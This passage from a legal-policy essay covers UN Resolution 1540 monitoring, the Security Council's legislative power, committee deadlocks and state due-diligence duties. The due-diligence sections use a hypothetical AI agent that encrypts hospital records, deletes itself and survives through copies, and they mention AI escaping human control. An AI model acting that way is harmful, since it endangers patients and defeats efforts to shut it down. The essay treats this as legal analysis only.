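| Export and trans-shipment controls (paragraph 3(d)) | None | Yes |

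The port state was in breach of paragraph 3(d) before the vessel arrived, because the paragraph requires states to have controls. It would still have been in breach if the vessel had gone to a real pesticide factory. A prohibition cannot replace export controls, because the police can enforce it only by proving what the firm knew. Under an export control, the firm needs a licence whatever its intentions, and shipping the vessel without one is itself an offence.

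The port state might argue that it has nothing to control because it makes no such equipment, but the committee has rejected a similar excuse for having no rules on accounting and physical protection. It reasoned that the duty binds every state and that uncontrolled territories can become "proliferation pathways". A better defence is that the vessel is not a "related material" for a state that never joined the Australia Group. That defence concerns which goods a state must control, so it cannot excuse having no controls at all.

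A state's controls can also fail without the state breaching the resolution. As South Africa told the UN Security Council, a licence application is unlikely to name a terrorist organisation as the user, and officials can identify a front company only if they have information about it, which usually requires other governments to share intelligence. In the example, the German officials had a licensing system and asked about the user, but were deceived. One such failure would not show that Germany's controls were ineffective.

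### The precedent of Resolution 1373

The Council had given orders of this kind once before, in Resolution 1373, which it adopted on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. During the 1990s it had set up war crimes tribunals, administered territories and settled borders, but Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that each of these measures was tied to a conflict in a particular place.

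Resolution 1373 required every state to freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven, cut off their supply of weapons and make it a crime to raise money for terrorism. It named no country and had no end date. The Council took several of the rules on money from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet entered into force, and so bound all states to rules that only a few had ratified.

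The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* describes the 2004 resolution as mirroring the approach of Resolution 1373. Both resolutions forbid state support, require domestic laws and set up a committee to receive reports. The precedent helped the sponsors. Spain argued that the new resolution continued the work of Resolution 1373, and that it would be hard to explain why the Council should not use Chapter VII again.

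Critics drew on the same precedent. India complained that Resolution 1373 and an earlier resolution on Al-Qaeda had produced repetitive reports and burdensome bureaucracy without matching results. According to *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, Resolution 1373 played a substantial role in the debate over India's anti-terrorism laws, which the country then strengthened. India had no vote on the resolution because it was not on the Council in 2001.

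### Whether the Council may legislate

The two resolutions look like legislation because they set general rules for every state, with no time limit. India was again not a member of the Council in 2004, and its ambassador objected in writing the day before the vote. His *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (Nambiar, 2004) protested that the Council was increasingly assuming legislative and treaty-making powers that the Charter did not envisage. India would not accept outside norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, national interests or sovereignty.

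Taken literally, this position is hard to reconcile with Article 25 of the Charter, under which India had agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. But India generally supported the draft, and had itself sponsored General Assembly resolutions on keeping these weapons from terrorists. Its concern was more that the Council was gaining power at the expense of the Assembly, where every state has a vote. In the open debate Nambiar asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and pointed out that the Council would both define the rules and supervise them.

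Pakistan argued that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was not the right one to oversee non-proliferation. It also thought the danger of private actors acquiring weapons of mass destruction was real but not imminent, and therefore not a threat to the peace under Article 39. After the vote, its ambassador repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", but said the sponsors' changes had allowed Pakistan to support the text. Iran similarly argued, in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*, that the Charter had given the Council no authority to act as a global legislature.

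Some international lawyers argue that the Council may use Chapter VII only in response to a specific situation. Ahlström replies that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the text of Article 39. The list of measures in Article 41 isn't exhaustive, so an order to pass laws can fall under that article.

Another legal objection is that the Charter lets the Council and the General Assembly make only recommendations about armaments in general. The International Court of Justice has also held that states are bound only by limits on their weapons that they have accepted. This objection is weaker against Resolution 1540, which does not reduce any state's arsenal, although paragraph 3 does set a standard for guarding what states have.

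Wang takes a middle position, arguing that in passing the resolutions the Council used its power for a purpose other than the one it was given for (*détournement de pouvoir*), but did not exceed its authority. The Council's defenders have the better argument on the wording of the Charter, but it is harder to say whether the Council ought to make general rules in this way.

The sponsors' main defence was urgency. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said negotiations could take years. Later experience supports that argument. The proposed treaty on crimes against humanity will have taken nine years to go from a finished draft to a negotiating conference, while Resolution 1540 took seven months from Bush's speech to the vote.

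But urgency justifies a temporary measure better than a permanent one. Algeria accepted that the Council should act "in an exceptional manner" but wanted treaty negotiations to start at the same time, and New Zealand called the resolution a "stopgap". Treaties have since covered parts of the subject, but none has replaced the resolution. The Council created the resolution's committee for no more than two years, but its mandate now runs until 30 November 2032, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

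Supporters also point to the unanimous vote and the wide consultation. More than 30 states outside the Council spoke in the open debate, and some of the changes they asked for appear in the final text. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst describe this effort as extensive and unusual, but add that the debate led to very few amendments and that the real negotiations took place in private. The rules applied to 191 governments, but only 15 had voted on them. At another open debate in 2007, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role and Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions", according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

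The last defence is that states choose their own means. France explained that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to decide on penalties, regulations and practical measures. This answers part of India's complaint, because parliaments still write the laws. But parliaments cannot choose to pass no law at all, and Brazil had asked for wording that took account of their independence. The freedom left to states is also why "appropriate" and "effective" are so vague. A more precise text would have been easier to apply, but it would have looked even more like legislation and might not have won fifteen votes.

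Spain, one of the sponsors of Resolution 1540, told the UN Security Council with unusual frankness that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community", and welcomed the consensus for that reason. The Council legislated again in 2014, when it ordered every state to criminalise travel abroad for terrorism. Wang believes changes in international politics have since made it impossible to expand this power. To judge whether states have accepted the Council's authority, Ahlström proposes much the same test as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, which is whether states carry out Resolution 1540.

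## How Resolution 1540 is monitored and what it has achieved

The 1540 Committee, which monitors the resolution, has no inspectors. It relies mostly on governments' reports about themselves, and it publishes its table on a country only if that country agrees. A small Group of Experts does the committee's detailed work.

### From national report to published matrix

The small port state that let the reactor vessel through has a criminal law against chemical weapons but no export controls. Its first step in the monitoring cycle is to write a national report on the measures it has taken. Several ministries usually have to contribute, because trade, finance, health and science officials may each be responsible for part of the resolution. The committee also encourages every state to name an official as its point of contact, who often helps prepare the report.

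The report goes to the experts, whom the UN Secretary-General appoints in consultation with the committee. They enter its contents in the 1540 matrix, a table with fields for the resolution's requirements. The committee has used these matrices since 2005. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the experts also draw on other official information, including what governments have told international organisations, so every UN member has a matrix, even if it has never reported.

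| Entry | Meaning | Possible use for the port state |
|---|---|---|
| X | The state has taken a relevant step, or has cited a law or government action as evidence of one | Its criminal law against chemical weapons |
| ? | The measures cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant | A general customs law that does not mention weapons materials |
| NA | The field does not apply, because the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities | Accounting for nuclear material, if the state has done this |
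| Blank | There is too little information for an X or a question mark | Export controls |

The experts send the matrix to the state for comment. Once they agree on the contents, the committee approves the matrix and, with the state's consent, publishes it on the committee's website. A government can therefore influence both what its matrix contains and whether outsiders see it. This makes the matrix less independent than an inspection report, but governments would probably share less if they expected the committee to use the information against them.

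The blank fields can help the port state decide what assistance to request. If it asks for help drafting an export control law, the committee tries to match it with a government or organisation willing to help. A trust fund managed by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs pays for workshops and training. The port state can also write a voluntary action plan or ask other countries to review its work. The Stimson Center counted 47 states that had written such plans. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan reviewed one another in 2017, but these reviews are less common than under narrower agreements, such as those on nuclear security.

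Some countries are still near the start of this process. The resolution had been binding on The Gambia for 22 years when the country's defence ministry and the UN disarmament office held a two-day workshop for senior officials in July 2026. The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026) reports that the workshop's aims included raising awareness of the resolution and identifying areas for future technical assistance.

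When a state reports a new law, the experts can update that state's matrix. Every few years, the committee also reviews implementation across all UN members.

### What the 2022 review counted

The committee's 2022 comprehensive review found that 185 of the 193 UN members had reported at least once. But 61 of those states, about a third, had never updated their first report.

| Part of the resolution | Share of possible measures on record in 2022 |
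|---|---|
| No state support for non-state actors (paragraph 1) | 79% |
| Laws prohibiting private activity (paragraph 2) | 77% |
| Border and export controls (paragraph 3(c) and (d)) | 51% |
| Accounting and physical protection (paragraph 3(a) and (b)) | 40% |

These are shares of the measures that states could have taken, so they do not show how many states have a complete set. The 51% for border and export controls could mean that half of states have every control and the other half have none, or that every state has about half of the controls it needs. The first situation would probably be easier for smugglers, who could send their goods through a state with no controls.

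States have made the most progress on the obligations that are easiest to meet. A parliament can prohibit private weapons activity in a single statute, while export controls require a list of goods, a licensing office and customs officers who can recognise the listed goods. The low figure for accounting and physical protection is harder to interpret, since many countries have little material to guard.

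The number of recorded measures rose by about 6% between 2016 and 2022. At that rate, border and export controls would take roughly half a century to reach the 79% that states have achieved on paragraph 1. This projection is rough because progress may be uneven across the resolution, and because the committee adopted a revised matrix in 2017, which may affect comparisons with earlier years.

The 1540 Committee states that the matrices behind these percentages are not a tool for measuring compliance, and that an X does not necessarily mean a state has met its obligation in that field. The matrix can also make a country look worse than it is, because a field may be blank when the state has an adequate law that it never reported.

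A recorded law is also weak evidence of enforcement. If the port state adopted a well-drafted export control act, the experts could replace several blanks with an X. But if the government hired no licensing staff and did not train its customs officers, the next reactor vessel would probably leave as easily as the last. Another country with the same statute and entries might regularly refuse doubtful licence applications.

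To tell these two countries apart, someone would need to know how many shipments each inspects, how many licences it refuses and how many cases it takes to court. Even then, a low number of prosecutions could mean either that few people are smuggling or that the police are not looking. A test with a dummy shipment would show more, but a government would have to agree to it.

It is also hard to tell how many of the recorded laws exist because of the resolution. Some countries had such laws before 2004 or needed them anyway under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Part of the 6% increase may come from experts learning about older measures. The resolution probably caused some of it, given the help states have received with drafting, but the review's totals cannot show how much.

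### Whether the resolution has prevented attacks

Terrorists have used weapons of mass destruction since 2004, but rarely. Kariuki's *We must work together in these committees to protect our citizens*, a British statement to the Security Council in November 2024, cited an investigation by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that held the armed group Da'esh, also known as Islamic State, responsible for a 2015 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Marea. Da'esh controlled territory at the time, and a law passed in Damascus would have had little effect there, so the attack does not show that the resolution is useless.

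Even a complete absence of attacks would be weak evidence that the resolution works, because such attacks were already rare. If terrorists would carry out a serious attack about once every ten years on average without the resolution, at random times, there would still be about an 11% chance of 22 years passing without one. A quiet period that long would be unusual, but chance could explain it.

Even if attacks had clearly become less common, the decline could have many causes. These weapons are hard to make and handle. Intelligence agencies focused much more on terrorism after 2001, and Resolution 1373 had already ordered states to cut off terrorists' money. In 2003 the United States also launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement among invited countries for intercepting suspect shipments. Because Resolution 1540 applied to every UN member at once, no group of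 countries without it can serve as a comparison.

Better evidence would be a shipment that customs officers stopped under a law passed because of the resolution. A few such cases would show that the controls can work, though not how many shipments got through. But governments often have reasons to keep such cases secret, especially when a foreign intelligence service supplied the information.

### A common minimum without penalties

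The best argument for the resolution is that it gave all states the same minimum duties, whereas earlier treaties had different members and rules. The matrix also helps officials see what these duties involve. The Stimson Center points out that preparing a report can improve coordination within a government, since the ministry that controls exports may otherwise have little contact with the one responsible for laboratories.

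Poorer states have also received practical help. VERTIC, an organisation that specialises in verifying and implementing treaties, has produced toolkits for drafting the necessary laws. In a pilot project focused on the Caribbean, the Stimson Center arranged for lawyers and students to draft prototype legislation for free. The World Customs Organization trains officials in enforcement. In 2011, Germany began hosting an annual industry conference, which later grew into a series of regional meetings.

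Some of this help has been very slow to arrive. In 2011 the Security Council asked the committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide for states to use voluntarily, and Stimson later reported that none had appeared. The committee eventually finished voluntary guides on export controls, and Britain congratulated it in a speech to the Council in November 2025 (UK government, *The UK reaffirms its commitment to working with all Council members*, 2025).

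Critics object to the lack of penalties. The system relies on offers of help and on governments' embarrassment about a poor record, which is much weaker pressure than financial blacklisting. But a state with too few trained officials could not comply even if it faced penalties. Penalties make more sense for governments that could comply but choose not to, and the matrix does not distinguish between the two groups because either may have many blank entries.

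The lack of a risk ranking is probably a more serious problem for small states. Stimson explains that the committee gives ostensibly equal weight to all parts of the resolution and has no systematic way to assess which gaps are most dangerous. A country with a busy container port and a landlocked country with one research reactor therefore work from the same template. Governments tend to start with the subjects they already care about or can most easily get assistance with. A state that can pass only one law a year could improve its matrix for several years without fixing its most dangerous gap.

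There is also evidence that many officials struggle with the existing system. A survey was sent to 105 of the 123 national points of contact that existed in 2020, and many of those who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role. The results are uncertain because only 34 replied. Those who did not reply may well have been less involved, in which case these difficulties are more common than the results indicate.

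Stimson sees promise in assistance that also supports a country's development. Better-trained customs officers, for example, can collect more import duties as well as look for weapons materials. This gives a finance minister a reason to pay for the work. But donors and governments may then choose projects for their economic value, and these may not be the ones that matter most for security.

### The committee without a chair

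The number of states that have reported has not changed since the 2022 review. *Briefing on the Work of the 1540 Committee* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, puts it at 185 in March 2026, with eight states yet to send a first report. The number of states with a point of contact had grown to 157. In December 2025 the committee held a training course for contacts in Latin America and the Caribbean, the first in that region since 2016.

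Only six of the nine posts in the Group of Experts were filled. The group also needed the committee's approval for its proposals under a "no-objection" procedure, which lets any of the committee's fifteen members, not only the five permanent ones, block them.

The United States wants the committee to supervise its experts less closely, while Russia wants it to direct them strictly. At a Council meeting in November 2025, the United States complained that one member's opposition had prevented the experts from attending regional meetings. Russia objected to what it saw as attempts to expand the experts' activities beyond their mandate. Britain called the objections to the experts' work unwarranted and counterproductive.

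Russia's position has some basis in the resolution's history, since Pakistan had expected the committee only to collect reports. Experts with a free hand could also gradually start to judge states. But attending a regional meeting hardly seems like judging anyone. The UN disarmament office has partly got around the problem by working with regional coordinators, whom a single Council member cannot block so easily.

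The committee had no chair in March either. The chair normally runs its meetings, briefs the Council and follows up unfinished work. The Council's ten elected members usually share out the chairs of all its committees, including those that oversee sanctions, and the five permanent members must then approve the list. Because they treat the list as a package, a dispute about one committee can leave all the others without a chair.

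In 2025 Council members did not settle the list of subsidiary body chairs until 29 May, the date of the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025). The delay in 2026 has been longer. Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) traces it first to American opposition to Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee. Colombia withdrew the bid in December 2025, but a harder dispute then arose over the Iran sanctions committee.

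The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran suspended UN sanctions and included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. Britain, France and the United States say that snapback restored the sanctions, and the committee that oversees them, in 2025. Russia and China say that snapback was invoked invalidly and that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025. They therefore refuse to approve a list that includes the Iran committee, and the Western members at first refused to approve one without it.

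Colombia proposed letting the Iran committee appoint its own chair and then having the Council publish the rest of the list separately. Most members agreed, including the three Western powers, which had strongly opposed separating the appointments. Russia and China were uncomfortable with the plan because it required a meeting of a committee they do not recognise.

The Council's president, a post that rotates monthly, has stood in for the missing chairs. The United States presented the 1540 Committee's annual report in March. Britain, the committee's usual vice-chair, submitted a programme of work running to January 2027, which the committee adopted, so its basic work has continued. But across all the committees the presidents have mostly kept to urgent tasks, partly because they are already busy. Some members also think that normal business would reduce the pressure to reach an agreement.

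There was still no agreement on 19 August, when the ten elected members and the five states due to join them in 2027 issued a joint statement. Latvia's Foreign Ministry's *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (2026) records their complaint that this was the longest delay in the Council's history and had already disrupted the committees' work. The states did not blame anyone, but Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, who called the delay Russian retaliation for the return of sanctions on Iran, with implicit Chinese support.

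The dispute does not involve the 1540 Committee, and all five permanent members say they support the resolution's aims. In August, the head of Security Council Report suggested that the Council let uncontested appointments go ahead while talks on the others continue, according to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* (2026). This would probably help the 1540 Committee, provided nobody contested its chair. But the states that want the Iran committee on the list would lose some bargaining power, which may be why the Council still negotiates all the appointments together.

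The dispute continued on 17 September, when Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the Iran sanctions (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Two weeks later, the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). In December 2025, the last month of its chair's term, the 1540 Committee adopted a plan for its next comprehensive review, which it has until December 2027 to complete.

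## What a state owes others and what happens when it fails

Resolution 1540 carries no penalties of its own, but a state that lets private people harm other countries may still have to answer to those countries under the general law of state responsibility. The main statement of that law is a set of articles the International Law Commission adopted in August 2001. According to Bodansky and Crook's *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, the UN General Assembly commended the articles to governments that December and left open whether they should become a treaty.

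### Private acts and a state's own failures

A state is not normally responsible for what private people do on its territory. Under Article 8, their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A few other articles cover special cases, such as a government that adopts private conduct as its own. The United Nations commentary on the articles quotes an arbitral tribunal's requirement that the claimant identify the actors, and their association with the state, "with reasonable certainty". Most attempts to hold a government directly responsible for the acts of an ownerless AI agent would fail that requirement.

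But the International Law Commission makes clear that a wrongful act can also be an omission. If police know that a gang is about to shell a village across the border and do nothing, their inaction is attributable to the state, even though the shelling is not. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied this reasoning to private companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for emissions from private businesses. The Court answered that the breach would be the state's own failure to regulate those businesses, so the emissions themselves need not be attributed to the state. By the same logic, a country attacked by an AI agent could bring a claim without knowing who runs the agent, as long as it can show which state failed to act.

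The standard for such failures is due diligence. A state must make reasonable efforts to prevent a harm, but it does not have to guarantee that the harm won't occur.

### From the *Alabama* to climate change

During the American Civil War, the Confederacy obtained warships in Britain, which was neutral. One of them, the *Alabama*, reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels. After the war, Britain and the United States sent the American claims to five arbitrators and agreed on the rules they should apply. Under these rules, a neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone from arming a ship in its territory if it had reasonable ground to believe that the ship would make war on a friendly state. According to *The Treaty of Washington*, Britain denied that this had been the law during the war but agreed to be judged by it.

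In *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)*, the arbitrators held that a neutral state must take care in exact proportion to the risk its failure would pose to the states at war. American diplomats had warned Britain while the *Alabama* was under construction in Liverpool, but Britain ordered its detention too late and then let the ship into colonial ports several times. The arbitrators rejected the excuse that British law gave the government too little power to act. They also held that a Nassau court's acquittal of another ship in the case, the *Florida*, did not excuse Britain.

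Britain did not have to pay for every Confederate cruiser. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant ship and became a warship near Madeira, and the arbitrators unanimously found no lack of diligence up to that point. The ship later secretly took on men in Melbourne, where the authorities were negligent. By three votes to two, the arbitrators held Britain responsible only for what the *Shenandoah* did after leaving Melbourne.

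In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania denied knowing about the mines that two British destroyers struck in its waters in October 1946. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ (1949) ruled that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself show that it knew about the mines. But because a victim usually cannot investigate on another state's territory, the Court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt.

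In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, for mine explosions that hit British ships in the channel. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. Albania had been watching the channel so closely that its forces had fired at passing ships. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and experts appointed by the Court estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. To test whether lookouts could have missed them, the experts sent out a small boat without lights on a moonless night, and observers at a monastery on the coast both saw and heard it. Lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but Albania did nothing to warn them.

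The judgment rested partly on the principle, which lawyers still cite, that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, outside Serbia's territory. ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007) held that Serbia had violated its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide, though it did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it. The duty to prevent depended on Serbia's capacity to influence the killers, whom it had long supported. Serbia could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because the duty was to try. The ruling concerned one treaty and the gravest of crimes, so it is doubtful that states must use their influence abroad against ordinary cybercrime.

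The climate opinion contains the Court's most detailed account of due diligence. A state needs laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them, and it must use them vigilantly. The more probable and serious the harm, the more it has to do. It should assess risks, use readily available technology, and notify and consult other states where necessary. The opinion is not binding, and these details concern environmental harm, but the Court drew them partly from older cases about other subjects.

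### The test applied to a server

Together these cases suggest a four-part test. The state must have known of the danger or had good reason to know, been able to do something about it, and failed to take reasonable measures. There must also be harm, or at least a serious risk of it.

Suppose an unidentified criminal rents a server in Uruguay to run an AI agent. The agent breaks into two Portuguese hospitals and encrypts their records. On Monday Portugal sends the Uruguayan authorities the server's address and a log of the attack. The police could get a court order and disconnect the machine that afternoon, but nobody answers the message until Friday. By then the agent has disabled ten more hospitals.

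Suppose instead that the agent disables all twelve hospitals within forty minutes and deletes itself. Nobody has warned Uruguay, which learns of the attack from the news.

| Part of the test | Warning ignored | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, from Monday | No, and renting a server is not suspicious |
| Capacity | Police could have disconnected the server within hours | Very little in forty minutes |
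| Reasonable measures | None for four days | Depends on the laws and emergency services Uruguay already had |
| Harm | Ten hospitals after the warning | Twelve hospitals |
| Breach, if the duty applies online | Probably | Probably not |

In the version with the warning, Uruguay is in much the same position as Britain was with the *Alabama*. It would probably be responsible for the ten later hospitals but not the first two, just as Britain did not have to pay for the *Shenandoah*'s earlier captures.

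If Uruguay had received no warning, Portugal could try to show that it must have known. Portugal would need evidence like that against Albania, but a server in a commercial data centre is much harder to notice than a ship laying mines close to shore. The argument would be stronger against a government that inspects most of the internet traffic crossing its borders, which gives governments a reason not to inspect it. Uruguay still could not answer the claim just by saying that it knew nothing. The Court also said in *Corfu Channel* that a state may have to explain what happened on its territory and, up to a point, what it did to find out.

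Uruguay would also be in a weaker position if it had no law against computer crime and no one to receive warnings. Inadequate laws did not excuse Britain in 1872. A very poor country might do better, since the Court said in its climate opinion that a state without the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may not be in breach. But it also said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

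The speed of AI agents makes preparation more important. Albania had almost two hours to warn the British ships. If an agent can finish an attack before a ministry can read an email, a duty that begins with a warning will prevent little. Most of the useful measures will be ones the state took beforehand, such as rules on what hosting companies must check.

### Whether the duty binds states online

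Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. Taken literally, the norm might not cover ordinary criminals, since only states and international organisations can commit internationally wrongful acts.

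France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since said that a binding duty exists. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not convinced, and the United States has said it has not found enough state practice to support a general duty. These last four governments can point out that states had the chance to call the rule binding and chose not to.

Supporters reply that *Corfu Channel* stated a general principle, which does not need new approval for each technology. A voluntary norm can also exist alongside a legal duty with similar content. The climate opinion partly supports them, because the Court rejected some states' argument that the duty to prevent harm covers only direct damage across a border, such as pollution of a shared river. But the Court was extending a duty about the environment, and it did not say that states must prevent every kind of harm.

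Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, whether the harm comes from malfunction or misuse. It adds that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. This is probably a smaller problem than it looks, because a government can foresee that people will use agents for attacks even if it cannot foresee which hospital an agent will attack.

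A state that knows about an attack from its territory and could easily stop it will struggle to legally justify doing nothing. It is much less certain that states must watch their networks or license hosting companies in advance.

### Whether states already have to regulate dangerous AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that every state already has a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They argue that the principle now extends to public health and dangerous technologies, and that it fits AI because experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

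Under the right to life, human rights treaties forbid governments to kill people arbitrarily and require them to protect life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that this duty to protect covers reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. The threat does not have to come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people from natural disasters, so Druzin and colleagues see no reason to exclude an AI system that has escaped human control. They also argue that a state must deal with threats that arise on its territory and endanger people abroad. The state would have to assess the risks, pass laws, license and supervise dangerous work, and investigate those responsible when something goes wrong.

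This argument has an advantage over general due diligence, which is that human rights courts and committees already exist and can hear complaints. It also does not depend on finding an agent's owner. But several of its steps are open to challenge, and the article acknowledges many of the problems:

- The status of the precautionary principle is uncertain. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule, and some scholars confine it to the environment.
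- Governments do not agree on what the principle requires. It may oblige a state to act, or it may only protect a state that chooses to act from legal complaints.
- The right to life does not bind private companies directly, and they build most advanced AI.
- Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take, so a government could claim to comply by passing a weak law.

Critics also object that precaution would give up AI's benefits because of speculative fears. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. This is a reasonable policy answer, but it does not show that states have accepted a legal duty. The climate opinion supports a more modest argument, because the Court treated precaution as a guide to how much diligence a state owes. On that reading,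 scientific disagreement would not excuse a government for ignoring plausible evidence of danger if it already had a duty to prevent the harm.

### Claims, countermeasures and force

If a state has failed in its duty, the country that suffered can respond in several ways.

| Response | Who decides to use it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for reparation | An international court or tribunal | Both states accept its jurisdiction |
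| Countermeasures | The injured state | The other state has breached a binding duty |
| Force under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine | The injured state | An armed attack, on a disputed reading of the law |
| Listing by the Financial Action Task Force | The task force | Weak controls on illicit money |

According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, the ICJ's position is that a state in breach must stop, guarantee that it will not repeat the breach and make full reparation. Reparation is the hardest of these to obtain. A claimant can establish a breach without showing that it caused damage, but compensation requires what the ICJ calls a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because the Court could not say with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have stopped the killings.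 The Court treated its declaration that Serbia had broken the law as sufficient satisfaction.

Portugal would face a similar difficulty. Uruguay could argue that if it had disconnected the server on Monday, the agent would have continued from a copy in another country. This defence may become common if agents routinely keep copies of themselves. If several countries had ignored warnings about the same agent, Portugal could claim against any of them separately, and Uruguay would not automatically be excused because the damage had other causes. Portugal would still have to prove how much of the damage each country had caused.

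Winning a case does not ensure payment either. The *Alabama* arbitrators awarded the United States 15.5 million dollars in gold but refused to cover the cost of hunting the cruisers. Britain's arbitrator would not sign the award, but Britain paid in 1873, according to a history on Project Runeberg. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain almost 844,000 pounds, and the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

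An injured state may take countermeasures without going to court. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, used to make the offending state comply. Portugal might suspend payments it owes Uruguay under a treaty, or enter the Uruguayan server remotely and disable the agent. It would generally have to first ask Uruguay to act, keep its response proportionate and stop once Uruguay complied. It could not use force. A state may always take unfriendly steps that break no legal duty, such as cutting voluntary aid.

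The disagreement about cyberspace has its greatest practical effect here. If due diligence online is only a voluntary norm, Uruguay has committed no breach by ignoring the message, and Portugal has no right to take countermeasures. That may be one reason some governments are reluctant to accept the duty, since they host many servers and could face countermeasures whenever a criminal used one. Countermeasures also favour powerful states. The United States would be far more likely to change Uruguay's policy by suspending a treaty than Uruguay would be to change American policy.

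Some governments claim a right to go further and use force. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state that has suffered such an attack by a private group may strike the group in another country without that country's consent if the government there will not or cannot stop the group. The United States relied on this argument when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in September 2014.

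Many governments, particularly in Latin America, reject or doubt the doctrine. They object that it lets the attacking state judge whether another government has done enough. The ICJ has not settled the question. In 2004 it described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another, but a year later it declined to decide whether states may defend themselves against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

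The "unwilling or unable" doctrine also fits badly with the due-diligence test, under which a government that did its best with few resources has done nothing wrong. Under the doctrine, that government's lack of capacity becomes a reason for another state to bomb its territory. Most cyberattacks would fall well short of an armed attack anyway. Even if an AI agent killed many people, destroying a data centre would be hard to defend as necessary if the agent had copies elsewhere or the building's owner could switch off the machine.

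### Listing by the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts a very different kind of pressure on states. It is a group of governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. According to U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, the group's main tool is a set of 40 recommendations on the laws and procedures that countries should have. Nearly every government has promised to comply, although the recommendations are not a treaty and most of the countries that follow them had no vote on them.

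Assessors from other countries examine a government's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with poor results normally gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can put it on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an action plan and deadlines. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, and the FATF asks other governments to apply extra checks or restrictions to business with those countries. To leave a list, a government must show that it has the political commitment and the institutions to sustain its reforms, according to GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*.

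Grey-listed countries face no official FATF sanctions (Maslen 2023, *Impact of FATF grey listing*). The pressure is supposed to come from banks and investors, who may regard a listed country as risky and move their money elsewhere. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement.

Listing seems to change laws. Research by Morse and by Jason Sharman found that governments usually responded to listing by improving their compliance with the FATF's standards. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. That figure includes unlisted countries, so it does not isolate the effect of listing. The FATF also acknowledged that countries were much worse at making their laws work. A listed government can pass a statute within months, but it may need years to train investigators and win convictions. The FATF at least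 rates effectiveness, which the 1540 matrix does not.

The evidence that markets react badly to a country's listing is more mixed. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a review by the law firm White & Case, reports three estimates of the damage.

| Data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|
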